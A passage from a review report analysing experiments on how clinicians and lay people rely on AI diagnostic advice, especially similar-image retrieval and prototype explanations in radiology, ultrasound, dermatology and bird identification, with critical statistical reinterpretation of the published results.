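Rumberger and colleagues' main analysis compares readings by the references people actually used. Readings with only the search tool were right 70.6 percent of the time and were 29 percent faster than readings with only the usual references, which were right 55.9 percent of the time. But the readers decided when to consult a reference. They answered 43 cases from their own knowledge when they didn't have the tool, compared with 11 when they did. Readings without any reference were right about 80 percent of the time, so the group that used only the usual references had lost many of its easy cases, which makes the tool look better by comparison.

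Radiologists were more accurate with the tool on 21 of the 48 cases, equally accurate on 18 and less accurate on 9. Five of the 36 radiologists were less accurate with the tool than without it. In three cases, two of the three radiologists working without the tool were right, but none of the three working with it were.

With so few readings per case, some of these reversals must be luck. If the tool had no effect and every answer had the same 68 percent chance of being right, we would expect fewer than one of 48 cases to go from two right answers to none. If that chance were 50 percent, we would expect about two. Three such cases justify checking what the tool retrieved for those patients, but they do not establish that the tool misled anyone. Rumberger and colleagues did not test the effect of confusing or irrelevant results, and they warn that a radiologist might mistake a retrieved case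 for strong evidence.

| Experiment | Readers | Scans | Right without the tool | Right with it | Same reader judged each scan both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Röhrich and colleagues, diffuse lung disease | 8 | 108 | 44.9% | 46.7% | No |
| Choe and colleagues, interstitial lung disease | 8 | 80 | 46.1% | 60.9% | Yes, 2 weeks apart |
| Haubold and colleagues, rare lung diseases | 5 | 50 | 18.4% | 33.6% | Yes, at least 3 months apart |
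| Böttcher and colleagues, interstitial lung disease | 2 | 14 | 35.7% | 46.4% | Yes, 6 weeks apart |
| Rumberger and colleagues, eye and orbital masses | 36 | 48 | 63.2% | 73.6% | No |

Accuracy was higher with the tool in all five experiments, though in two of them the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The last column matters more for over-reliance. When different people read a scan with and without the tool, researchers can't see whether the tool changed anyone's answer. When the same person reads it both ways weeks apart, the answer may change for reasons unrelated to the tool, since doctors do not always give the same diagnosis twice. In a judge-advisor design, each reader would answer, search the archive, and then answer again, so researchers could count how often readers switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the retrieved cases.

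### Where retrieval tools stand

Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026) review the field in *Mind the gap* and find little clinical use. In a 2024 survey they cite, 48 percent of European radiologists said they used AI, but mostly to detect or classify findings or to help with reports. Spada and colleagues state that no commercial retrieval system exists for clinical radiology. That cannot be right, because Böttcher and colleagues tested software that was already on sale, and Haubold and colleagues describe an earlier version as available to hospitals. Spada and colleagues may still be right that few hospitals have adopted such tools.

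According to the review, the main obstacles are a shortage of archives with confirmed diagnoses, a lack of agreement on how to measure similarity, and uncertainty about regulation. The first is directly relevant to over-trust because a radiologist who compares a new scan with an old one usually has to trust the old diagnosis without checking it. An archive labelled from unverified reports could therefore pass on the mistakes in those reports. Spada and colleagues warn that without a reliable diagnosis, even the closest visual match can mislead.

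Lower-ranked results also tend to look less like the query scan. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval* (Choe, Choi and colleagues, 2024), two chest radiologists rated scans retrieved for patients with obstructive lung disease. They judged 81 percent of the first results similar to the query scan, but only 50 percent of the fifth. How often results share the query's label also varies by disease. In *Deep-learning-based 3D content-based image retrieval system on chest HRCT* (2025), an average of 94 percent of the top five results did so when the patient had interstitial lung disease, compared with 64 percent when the patient had something else.

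The review lists one newer study with readers, by Park and colleagues (2025), in which nine people classified 100 CT scans with the help of the three most similar images. Both accuracy and agreement improved. Spada and colleagues call for larger studies across several hospitals that follow radiologists as they use the tools on new patients.

### A prototype beside a diagnosis

In an experiment published in 2024, a team led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested how doctors respond when a similar image comes with a deliberately wrong diagnosis. They recruited 220 physicians in the United States: 132 radiologists and 88 who worked in internal or emergency medicine. Three-quarters of the physicians were residents.

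Each physician judged eight chest X-rays with advice from ChestAId, which the researchers described as a deep-learning tool that performed about as well as experts. The tool did not exist; a panel of radiologists had written the advice in advance. Each physician received correct advice on six X-rays and wrong advice on two, chosen at random.

The researchers also randomly assigned each physician to one kind of explanation. One group saw boxes around the parts of the X-ray that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw a prototype, an X-ray typical of the tool's diagnosis, with a note that the tool had found the two images similar. Three radiologists drew the boxes and picked the prototypes to match the tool's stated confidence, which varied from 65 to 94 percent. At high confidence, the boxes fitted more tightly and the prototypes were more classic examples of the disease.

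For each patient, the physician read a short history and examined the X-ray, then clicked to see the advice. They could accept it, edit it, or discard it and write their own diagnosis.

| Advice | Right with a box | Right with a prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Wrong | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |

When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes did clearly better than those who saw prototypes, by 7.5 points. Without two of the patients, the gap shrinks to 3.7 points. One had a rib fracture, which 64 percent of physicians identified with a box and 46 percent with a prototype. The other had a hiatus hernia, where part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, and 97 percent identified it with a box and 80 percent with a prototype. A fracture is easy to overlook, and a box shows where it is, but a physician given an X-ray of someone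 else's fracture still has to search for it.

With wrong advice, the physicians who saw prototypes did slightly better, by 2.5 points. The rough 95 percent interval for that difference is

$$0.261-0.236\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.261\times0.739}{238}+\frac{0.236\times0.764}{191}}$$

or about −6 to +11 points. Prototypes may have led to slightly more errors than boxes or to considerably fewer. The true interval is probably wider, because the formula treats every reading as independent although most physicians contributed two. With this many readings, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only a difference of about 12 points or more.

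The results for individual patients are no more conclusive, since each kind of explanation did better on four of the eight. One patient had a clear X-ray that the model labelled as pneumonia, as in the example that opened this report. Eleven of 28 physicians recognised the X-ray as normal when they saw a prototype (a typical pneumonia X-ray) beside it, compared with 6 of 28 who saw a box. On the X-ray with the rib fracture, where the wrong advice was a lung nodule, 2 of 31 were right with a prototype, compared with 6 of 27 with a box.

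A hospital would have to weigh the loss on correct advice against the possible gain on wrong advice. If both kinds of error matter equally and the hospital saw the same rates, prototypes would give better overall accuracy than boxes only with a model that is right less than a quarter of the time. If the gain on wrong advice were 11 points, the top of the interval, boxes would still be better with any model that is right more than about 59 percent of the time. Prototypes could be preferable with a more accurate model only if missing its errors did much more harm than rejecting its correct diagnoses.

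The prototypes may also have been easier to reject than nearest neighbours. In the Kannada experiment, typical examples made misclassified digits look less correct than close neighbours did. The same might be true of X-rays, but the Johns Hopkins experiment did not show anyone nearest neighbours.

### Did the prototypes cause the errors?

Physicians who received wrong advice with a prototype ended with a wrong diagnosis about 74 percent of the time. We can't tell how much the prototype contributed to these errors, because every physician saw some kind of explanation and none saw the wrong diagnosis alone.

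The tool may not have caused some of the errors. More than half of the physicians missed the rib fracture even when the tool correctly reported it and showed a prototype, so many would probably have missed it without the tool. Physicians looked at each X-ray before seeing the advice, but the researchers did not ask for a diagnosis at that point, so RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated. Physicians could also reject the tool's wrong diagnosis and give a different wrong one, so 74 percent is not the share who accepted the advice.

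The Johns Hopkins team instead tried to measure trust through speed. Their measure, "simple trust", divides how far the final diagnosis agreed with the advice by the time the physician spent considering it:

$$\text{simple trust}=\frac{\text{percent alignment with the advice}}{\text{seconds spent on the advice}}$$

Complete agreement after 5 seconds would score 20, and complete agreement after 20 seconds would score 5. Disagreement makes the score negative, so discarding the advice after 5 seconds would score −20. A score near zero means the physician took a long time, whatever they decided. The researchers interpret a high score as "reliance without verification".

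Simple trust was higher with boxes than with prototypes, whether the advice was correct or wrong. The researchers conclude that boxes could make over-reliance worse. But over-reliance would have to produce more errors when the advice was wrong, and the physicians who saw boxes did not make significantly more of those errors.

The measure also mixes trust with the time a display takes to read. A box marks the place to check, while a prototype adds a second X-ray. When the advice was wrong, physicians spent an average of 19.6 seconds with boxes and 23.5 with prototypes. If 75 percent of each group agreed completely with the advice, 25 percent disagreed completely, and everyone took their group's average time, simple trust would still be higher with boxes (2.6) than with prototypes (2.1). A quick decision may mean that the physician skipped the check, or that the box made the check faster.

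In the maze experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking easier. Here, the prototypes seem to have added seconds to checking without clearly making it more effective. Physicians rated the tool's usefulness and their own confidence about the same with either explanation.

### Estimating the age of a fetus

A smaller experiment on ultrasound does include a stage in which clinicians saw predictions without explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician to estimate gestational age (how far along the pregnancy is) from images of the fetal head. Sonographers normally measure the head and look the result up on a growth chart. Here they had to judge by eye, which none had trained to do.

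Each clinician worked through 65 images in three stages, at least a day apart. They first gave estimates on their own, then with a model's prediction, and finally with the prediction and prototypes. The model, adapted from ProtoPNet, gave its answer as a range of about two weeks. Because all 65 prototypes would have been too many to show, the researchers removed the model's weaker connections until four prototypes accounted for 80 percent of its reasoning on average. Clinicians saw these as marked regions in the test image and in earlier scans, and were told to read them as "this looks like that".

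The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with predictions, and 14.3 days with predictions and prototypes. Only the first improvement was significant. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on this task by copying it, and they lost more accuracy by ignoring it than by trusting it.

The averages hide large differences between clinicians. From the second stage to the third, error fell for six clinicians, two of them by 7.1 days, and rose for four, two of them by more than 4 days. One clinician's estimates fell within the model's range 49 percent of the time with predictions alone and 98 percent of the time with prototypes, and this clinician's error fell by 7.1 days. For another, agreement dropped from 97 to 69 percent and error rose by 4.4 days. This second clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the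 algorithm thought". Two others agreed with the model on every image in both stages, and their errors barely changed.

Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, such as their age or experience, predicted who would benefit. But clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to improve. In the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, physicians' ratings did not reflect the effect on their work. Because only ten people took part, this result is worth studying further but is not yet dependable.

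Since the answers were numbers, Nicolson and colleagues could not measure reliance by counting changes between right and wrong. They used the weight of advice, which compares how far a person moved with how far away the model's estimate was:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{first estimate}-\text{second estimate}}{\text{first estimate}-\text{model's estimate}}$$

A weight of 0 means that the clinician did not change their estimate, and 1 means that they adopted the model's. If a clinician first estimates 30 weeks, the model estimates 26 and the clinician changes to 27, the weight is 3/4, or 0.75. The average was 0.65 with predictions alone and 0.71 with prototypes, again not a significant difference. Trust ratings did not change significantly either, and if anything they fell.

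The researchers also compared the model's error with the clinician's unaided error on each image, because the weight of advice does not measure whether following the model was wise. They counted moving towards a model estimate worse than the clinician's own as over-reliance, and not moving towards a better one as under-reliance. Reliance was appropriate on 65.8 percent of images with predictions and on 69.2 percent with prototypes. In the last stage, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

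This definition can label an improvement as over-reliance. Suppose the true age is 28 weeks, the clinician first says 27 and the model says 30. The model's estimate is further from the truth than the clinician's, so any move towards it counts as over-reliance, even if the clinician changes the estimate to exactly 28. This is possible because errors in opposite directions can partly cancel, which does not happen when people choose between a right and a wrong diagnosis. The figures are therefore not comparable with over-reliance rates from the other experiments.

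The effect of the prototypes is also hard to isolate because everyone saw them last, on images they had already judged twice. Nicolson and colleagues also tested the change as though each stage had different participants. Comparing each clinician with themselves, using the published individual changes, gives a 95 percent interval from an improvement of 4.5 days to a deterioration of 1.7 days. Even a real improvement might come from practice. A second group that repeated the task with predictions alone would have shown how much practice contributed.

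## What happens in dermatology when a model shows similar lesions?

Doctors recognise skin disorders partly by their resemblance to cases they remember, so an archive of labelled skin images seems likely to help. Two experiments tested this with the same archive. Similar images did not improve accuracy in one, but accuracy was 22.7 percentage points higher with them in the other.

### A classifier's knowledge in pictures

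In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval with Deep Classification Features*, Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2018) asked whether similar images contain as much diagnostic information as a classifier's answer. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on three collections of 888, 2,750 and 16,691 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a lit magnifier held to the skin. For each new lesion, they recorded the network's prediction. They also used the network's internal features to find the most similar images in the archive, and calculated the share with each diagnosis. If four of five similar images were melanomas, the estimated probability of melanoma was 0.8.

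With 16 similar images, the count was about as good at detecting skin cancer as the network's own probabilities. When one cancer and one harmless lesion were picked at random, the count gave the cancer the higher score 84, 81 and 85 percent of the time in the three collections, and the network's probabilities did so 83, 81 and 85 percent of the time. Two similar images were too few, at least in the largest collection, where the count's figure fell to 79 percent.

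Retrieval also worked better for diseases the network had not been trained on. A network trained on three diagnoses cannot predict a fourth, but it may still find images similar to a lesion with that diagnosis. When Tschandl and colleagues tested such networks on a collection with eight diagnoses, searching that collection for similar images scored about twice as high as the networks' own predictions.

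The researchers hoped that doctors would do even better by picking out the most relevant images instead of counting labels. A doctor who saw that the retrieved images looked nothing like the lesion could also conclude that the network was no help in that case. But no doctors took part in the study. Its funder, MetaOptima, also sold a visual search tool to clinicians.

Matching the classifier's accuracy is also only a limited reason to show similar images, because images retrieved using features from the classifier's own later layers tend to repeat its mistakes. They can improve on the prediction only through what the doctor notices in them.

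### 302 readers and four kinds of support

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, tested the idea with 302 readers from 41 countries. More than half were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology residents or general practitioners. The readers used a website designed mainly for phones and tablets. The model, a ResNet-34 network, correctly classified 80.3 percent of a public test set.

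Each test contained 28 lesions, four from each of seven diagnostic classes. Readers diagnosed each lesion alone and then again with one of four kinds of support:

- the network's probability for each of the seven classes
- a single probability that the lesion was malignant
- similar images with known diagnoses
- the share of earlier human readers who had chosen each class

The seven probabilities raised readers' accuracy from 63.6 to 77.0 percent. Neither the similar images nor the single probability of malignancy improved it. Readers spent an average of 16.5 seconds per lesion with similar images, 4.6 seconds with the seven probabilities, and 5.6 seconds with no support.

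The time it takes to compare images can't fully explain why similar images didn't help, because readers took only 5.2 seconds with the malignancy probability and didn't benefit from that either. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that support has to fit the task. A probability of malignancy helps a doctor decide whether to take a biopsy, but it doesn't identify which of seven diagnoses is right.

The similar images had a related problem. The system always showed the four closest images from every class, 28 in all, so each diagnosis had the same number of examples. In the 2018 study, the useful information was how many of the similar images had each label, and here that number never changed. Readers had to find the best match by eye, much like the people who compared a bird with five rival species. Those people rejected more wrong labels, but they had only five photographs to compare and a prediction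 to judge.

The average could also have stayed the same because gains and losses cancelled out. Tschandl and colleagues report how often readers changed their answers after seeing probabilities. They don't report this for similar images, although readers answered before and after seeing those too.

### Support that readers ignore

Readers could enlarge the thumbnails of similar images but seldom did, and they did so less often as they went through more lesions. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that readers tended to ignore this support over time. Enlarging an image is only a rough sign of use, and the 16.5 seconds suggest that many readers at least tried to compare the pictures. Still, small thumbnails on a phone are hard to judge without enlarging.

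This fits the maze experiments, in which people checked the AI's answer more when checking was easy. Reading seven numbers takes a moment, but comparing a lesion with 28 others is harder than the original task, and a reader who is unsure what separates two diagnoses may learn nothing from the comparison.

Similar images can't affect readers who ignore them, so under-use makes any effect on over-trust harder to detect. Suppose the images lower RSR from 75 to 55 percent when readers study them, but readers do so in only one case in five. Overall RSR then falls only to 71 percent. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 55 percent, a study needs about 85 decisions per group that count towards RSR, but it needs about 1,900 to detect a fall to 71 percent.

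A hospital that saw no harm in such a trial might wrongly conclude that similar images are safe. If a designer then made the images quicker to use, readers would look at them more often, which could increase both the benefits and the harm. Trials of retrieval tools should therefore record how often readers open the images. Analysing only the cases where readers opened them would not solve the problem, because readers choose when to look. The radiologists, for example, consulted references mostly on hard scans.

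### What the faulty predictions show

The 2020 paper is better known for a second experiment, which found that wrong advice misled readers at every level of experience, including experts. In it, 155 readers diagnosed lesions before and after seeing the network's seven probabilities. For two lesions in each test, the researchers rearranged the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest one. The median reader's accuracy rose by 9.5 points with genuine probabilities and fell by 6.3 with rearranged ones.

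Tschandl and colleagues altered only the probabilities, and none of the 155 readers in this experiment saw similar images. The result therefore does not show that similar images mislead anyone, though people sometimes cite it as a warning about AI support in general. The researchers leave open whether explanations would reduce the harm. Their retrieval display showed every class equally and had no top answer to change, so an equivalent fault would have required false labels or badly chosen images.

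The network's natural mistakes might also cause a different loss from the 6.3 points measured here. A network usually confuses lesions that look alike, so its real errors should be harder to reject than a randomly chosen diagnosis, which may be absurd for the lesion shown. But swapping probabilities probably gave the wrong diagnosis the high probability that the network had assigned to the right one. Readers were more likely to switch when the network's top diagnosis had a much higher probability than their own choice, so the altered advice may have been more persuasive than a typical error.

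### Six labelled neighbours in Zurich

Retrieval did much better in a small experiment at University Hospital Zurich. In *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023) recruited a dermatologist with more than 25 years of experience and eight residents with one to five years. Each diagnosed a different random set of 100 dermoscopic images. After a day's break, they diagnosed the same images again, rotated by 180 degrees, with the six most similar archive images beside each one. Each similar image had a coloured border showing its diagnosis.

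The retrieval system was built on EfficientNetB4, another image network, with an extra training step. The researchers made a saliency map, a type of heat map, for each image and retrained the network on the image and map together to focus it on the lesion. Averaged across the seven diagnoses, the closest match had the right diagnosis 84 percent of the time, up from 77 percent without the maps. Readers never saw the maps, and none of them used the system without the extra training, so the reader experiment does not show whether that training helped them.

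The readers' average accuracy rose from 62.2 to 84.9 percent, and all nine improved. The dermatologist's accuracy rose from 85 to 92 percent, and the weakest resident's from 38 to 79 percent. Gassner and colleagues also counted how often readers changed their diagnoses, which most of the radiology studies did not do. Readers corrected 224 wrong diagnoses and changed 20 right ones to wrong ones.

The system had few chances to lead readers into mistakes. The most common label among the six similar images was right about 90 percent of the time, and the figures for individual readers imply that it was wrong on only 92 of the 900 images. This limits what can be concluded from the small number of spoiled answers, which Gassner and colleagues take as an important sign that the system does not lead readers into confident mistakes. In 12 of the 20 spoiled answers, the reader had switched to the diagnosis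 that most of the similar images had.

The paper doesn't report how often readers were initially right on those 92 images. If they were right on half, they gave up 12 of 46 right answers when the similar images suggested the wrong answer, which is an RSR of 74 percent. Even if they were right on all 92, RSR would be 87 percent. Both figures are well below 96 percent, the share of all initially right answers that readers kept (540 of 560). The other eight answers that went from right to wrong did not match the majority label, and some of them may reflect the changes doctors make when they read an image twice.

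The gain in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because no group read the images twice without support. Readers may have remembered some lesions after a single day. They also saw 600 labelled images during the second reading, a fair amount of training for a resident.

The mix of lesions may have helped as well. Almost 80 percent of the test images were nevi, or ordinary moles, so a reader could have scored nearly that much by calling everything a nevus. About two-thirds of the archive images were also nevi, and seeing six similar images that were mostly nevi would have nudged readers towards that answer. Wrong diagnoses of melanoma fell from 171 in the first reading to 81 in the second. But missed melanomas also fell, from 21 to 14 of 64, so readers were not just choosing "nevus" more often.

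Both the 2020 experiment and the Zurich one retrieved images from HAM10000, a public collection of about 10,000 skin lesions. The most important difference was probably the display. In Zurich the six images could come from any class, and their majority label was usually right, so readers could have gained much of the benefit without comparing any pictures. The dermatologist and the best resident were more accurate than the majority label, but the other seven readers would have done better if they had copied it every time.

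An experiment could separate the effect of the labels from that of the images by showing one group only the six labels. If that group did as well as readers who also saw the images, the similar images would mainly be another way to present a prediction, and its errors could mislead readers in much the same way.

### Lay people and three matching images

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) gives the most direct comparison between showing people similar images and showing them only the model's prediction. In the first of its two experiments, 623 lay people each classified 12 photographs as melanoma or nevus. The model, a vision transformer, was right on 10 of the 12.

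Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of four displays. One group saw the prediction with the model's confidence. The other groups also saw a heat map, three similar images or a written explanation. GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the explanations after being told which diagnosis to justify. The three similar images always had the predicted diagnosis, so their labels matched the prediction even when it was wrong. Two of the images came from patients with a similar skin tone and one from a patient with a different skin tone.

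People judged each photograph with and without the AI. The table gives the change in their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Shown with the prediction | Model right | Model wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Three similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped people most when the model was right also hurt them most when it was wrong. Similar images increased the benefit of correct predictions by 2.3 points and the harm of wrong ones by 2.4 points. As in the bird-naming experiment, the images seem to have made people more willing to follow the model without making them better at spotting its errors. At those rates, similar images improve overall accuracy with any model that is right more than about half the time, even though people accept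 more of its mistakes.

The extra harm from similar images is small enough that it could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues report a significant difference from the bare prediction only for written explanations, with an interval of ±4.5 points. If the estimate for similar images is about as precise, their true effect when the model is wrong could be anywhere from 2 points less harm to 7 points more than the bare prediction.

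Three dermatologists also rated how accurate and informative each explanation was. When the model was right but the explanation was poor, people benefited 9.2 points more from written explanations than from similar images. One possible reason is that people noticed when the images were a bad match, as was hoped in the 2018 study, and became less accurate because they doubted a correct prediction.

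Xu and colleagues suggest that similar images are a safer choice for the public than written explanations because the images encourage active comparison. The table supports choosing images over written explanations, but showing the prediction alone did the least harm when the model was wrong.

### Physicians with few right answers to lose

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. The researchers focused on four conditions, including Lyme disease and a type of skin lymphoma, and mixed in others. They chose the photographs so the model would be right on about 79 percent of them. The four displays were the same as before.

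Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy with any display. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience due to expertise. In an MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that incorrect assistance did not mislead clinicians. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026), a paper on deference to AI, cites the experiments as evidence that experienced physicians are more resilient than lay people.

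A simpler explanation is that the physicians had few right answers to give up, since without the AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5 percent of the time. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the model's wrong diagnosis would have been misled, but accuracy would not have changed. The lay people started at about 70 percent, so their accuracy had much more room to fall. To show resilience, the researchers would need to count how often physicians adopted the model's wrong diagnosis, whether or not their own had been right.

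Xu and colleagues compare the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task, to try to account for its difficulty. They call participants deferential if the only photographs they got right were ones the model also got right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 points higher among students. But this measure doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. If the model got two photographs wrong, a physician who ignored it and was right 11.5 percent of the time would still have a 78 percent chance of missing both and counting as deferential. This may also help explain why deferential participants had been less accurate without the AI.

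Xu gives a plausible reason to expect a difference anyway. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's own department, Columbia DBMI, Xu says that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence. Similar images could work the same way, since someone who knows which features matter can see where two lesions differ. The experiment with physicians doesn't test this well.

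The physicians' larger problem was failing to use good advice. The right diagnosis was on the screen for about four photographs in five, but the share of physicians whose first diagnosis was right rose by 21.5 points with the AI, to about 33 percent. Many seem to have added the model's diagnosis lower on their list, because the share with the right answer among their three diagnoses rose from 16.1 to about 60 percent. First diagnoses improved most with the bare prediction (25.8 points) and least with written explanations (17.7 points), with similar images somewhere between, but even the difference between the best and worst displays was not statistically significant.

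In both experiments, half of the displays showed the AI's advice before people gave their own answer. This made no clear difference to final accuracy. The share of deferential people was 8.4 percentage points higher among lay people who saw the advice first, but this difference was not significant. It was 19 points higher among physicians who saw written explanations first.

None of this settles how dermatologists would respond to similar images beside a prediction. A 2025 eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested 76 dermatologists with and without explanations of the AI's predictions, but the explanations were not similar images. Accuracy, averaged over melanomas and harmless lesions, was 79.9 percent with predictions alone and 82.7 percent with explanations. Thirty-four dermatologists did better with explanations and 20 did worse.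 These averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong.

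## What happens when the retrieved examples are misleading?

A retrieved case is misleading if it points the reviewer towards a wrong answer, even if the case is genuine and correctly labelled.

Besides making a wrong prediction look correct, misleading examples can make a correct one look doubtful and lead the reviewer to reject it. The table shows the four possible combinations.

| Prediction | Examples | What the examples encourage | What a careful reviewer should do |
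|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Support it | Accepting a right answer | Accept it after checking that the features the images share matter for the diagnosis |
| Right | Contradict it | Rejecting a right answer | Look again, and keep the prediction if the findings in the query case support it |
| Wrong | Support it | Accepting a wrong answer | Look for findings in the query case that the examples lack, and reject the prediction if they rule it out |
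| Wrong | Contradict it | Rejecting a wrong answer | Look again, and see whether the examples' diagnosis fits better |

The reviewer can't tell which row applies without already knowing whether the prediction is right. They see only whether the examples support the prediction, so in practice there are only two routines to follow, one for each case.

If the examples support the prediction, the reviewer should check whether the search could have returned examples that contradict it, since a search limited to the predicted class always returns matching labels. If the examples contradict the prediction, the reviewer should re-examine the prediction but not reject it automatically, because it may still be right.

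### How a search returns misleading cases

The simplest cause of misleading examples is a wrong label in the archive. Suppose 5 percent of labels are wrong at random and the system shows three neighbours. At least one neighbour will have a wrong label in about 14 percent of searches, but all three will have wrong labels in only about 1 in 8,000. Random errors are therefore much more likely to cast doubt on a correct prediction than to make all three neighbours support a wrong one.

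Labelling errors are often systematic, though. If the doctors at one hospital habitually report a certain harmless shadow as pneumonia, images with that shadow will share the wrong label, and a model trained on them will learn the mistake. When the model misdiagnoses a new image with that shadow, the labels on the retrieved examples will match its wrong prediction. A reviewer can discover the error only by reading the retrieved images as well as their labels.

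The search may also match images on something irrelevant. For example, a hospital might X-ray its sickest patients with a portable scanner that prints a small mark in the corner of each film. Many of these patients have pneumonia, so a network may learn to use the mark as a sign of pneumonia. It would then predict pneumonia for a film from that scanner that shows none, and a search based on its internal features would return pneumonia films with the same mark. These examples would seem to confirm the prediction, even though the network's reliance on the mark produced both.

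A nearest-neighbour search ranks whatever is stored, so it returns examples even when nothing in the archive resembles the query case. If a patient's disease is missing from the archive, the search returns the closest images of other diseases. The similarity scores may be unusually low, but that helps only if the screen shows them and the reviewer knows what a normal score is.

Some cases with different diagnoses look alike. In the 2022 bird experiment, Nguyen and colleagues listed the species that people most often confused, using photographs on which fewer than a quarter of answers were right. Among people who saw plain neighbours, 21 failed to reject the wrong label "western gull" for a California gull, and 12 failed to reject "American crow" for a fish crow. Among people who saw no neighbours, 17 failed to reject "common tern" for a Forster's tern. The neighbours may not have caused these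 mistakes, but they offer little help when the difference barely shows in a photograph. Birders usually tell the two crows apart by their calls, and a doctor comparing cases that look alike needs a patient history or a biopsy more than another image.

### Prototypes that show the wrong feature

Models that use prototypes to explain their outputs can also fail by showing a prototype that lacks the feature it should illustrate. This is hard to check on real scans because few come with a record of every relevant feature. *FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses artificial lung nodules generated from six known features, including roundness, size and edge sharpness.

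The study tested two models that show one prototype per feature. For most features, a prototype counted as correct if it was within one point of the true value on a five-point scale. Between 86 and 100 percent of prototypes passed, depending on the model and the feature.

This is a lenient test. If all five values were equally common, a prototype with the middle value would pass 60 percent of the time. A reader also sees six prototypes for each nodule, so the errors accumulate. If errors on different features were independent, 21 percent of nodules would have at least one wrong prototype in one model and 29 percent in the other.

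Yet when Gallée and colleagues classified the nodules using only the chosen prototypes, the result was within one point of the right class about 98 percent of the time. A wrong prototype would therefore usually appear beside a right prediction, and the main danger is that it would lead the reader to reject that prediction. The study had no human participants, so it cannot show how often that would happen.

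### Birders and matching photographs

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) tested all four combinations with similar cases. The 136 participants were recruited through birdwatching and conservation groups and an online recruitment site. A short identification test separated 83 experts, who averaged 84 percent, from 53 non-experts, who averaged 39 percent.

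Each person named 12 birds, first alone and then with a model's prediction and an explanation. The researchers randomly assigned 67 people to see the three most similar training photographs. The other 69 read a generated sentence about the bird's appearance, for example that it had a yellow belly and a grey head. The photographs could show any species and had no captions, so people had to recognise the birds in them.

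Morrison and colleagues chose the 12 birds so that the model was right on six, although it was right on 86 percent of the test photographs they drew from. They call an explanation "correct" if all three example photographs show the predicted species, and "incorrect" if at least two show a different species. Half of the right predictions and half of the wrong ones came with "correct" explanations, and the rest came with "incorrect" ones. A "correct" explanation of a wrong prediction therefore shows three photographs of the wrong species.

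They also varied how assertively the system spoke. It might say that the bird was "definitely" a certain species, that it "might be" one, or simply that it was one. This made no measurable difference to RAIR or RSR. What the photographs showed made a large one:

| Participants | Photographs | RSR | RAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Support the prediction | 29% | 56% |
| Experts | Contradict the prediction | 57% | 40% |
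| Non-experts | Support the prediction | 4% | 91% |
| Non-experts | Contradict the prediction | 6% | 65% |

When the model was wrong, experts gave up 71 percent of their right answers if the photographs supported the model's answer and 43 percent if they didn't. The experts who saw photographs were right on about 46 percent of the birds unaided. If that rate was the same for both kinds of photographs, the 71 and 43 percent figures are each based on about 58 answers, and a rough 95 percent interval for the 28-point difference is 11 to 45 points.

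Experts were also more willing to accept a right prediction when the photographs supported it, though the evidence for that difference is weaker. They seem to have become more willing to follow the model in general, like the people in the bird-naming experiment by Casolin and colleagues. Contradictory photographs led experts to reject more wrong predictions, but also some right ones.

The non-experts' RSR figures mean little because these participants had so few correct answers to begin with. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the same 136 people, reports accuracy figures from which we can calculate that non-experts who saw photographs named only 25 of 300 birds correctly on their own. Their RAIR is far better supported, and it shows that contradictory photographs often led them to reject correct advice. Their final answers were right for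 49 percent of birds when the photographs supported the prediction and 37 percent when the photographs contradicted it.

Among experts who read sentences, RSR was 49 percent when the sentence fitted the predicted species and 40 percent when it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Morrison and colleagues conclude that examples are more deceptive than text, but it is better to follow their own warning against comparing the two directly, because three photographs and a short sentence contain different information.

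Later papers have not always described these results accurately. In their review of earlier work, Casolin and colleagues write that examples which disagreed with the model were particularly deceptive. That is true only when the model was right; when it was wrong, the deceptive photographs were the ones that agreed with it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports that incorrect explanations reduced accuracy, especially for non-experts, but omits the harm that "correct" photographs did to experts. Predicting an explanation's effect requires knowing whether the model's prediction was right, as well as whether the explanation was correct.

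### Why did the experts give way?

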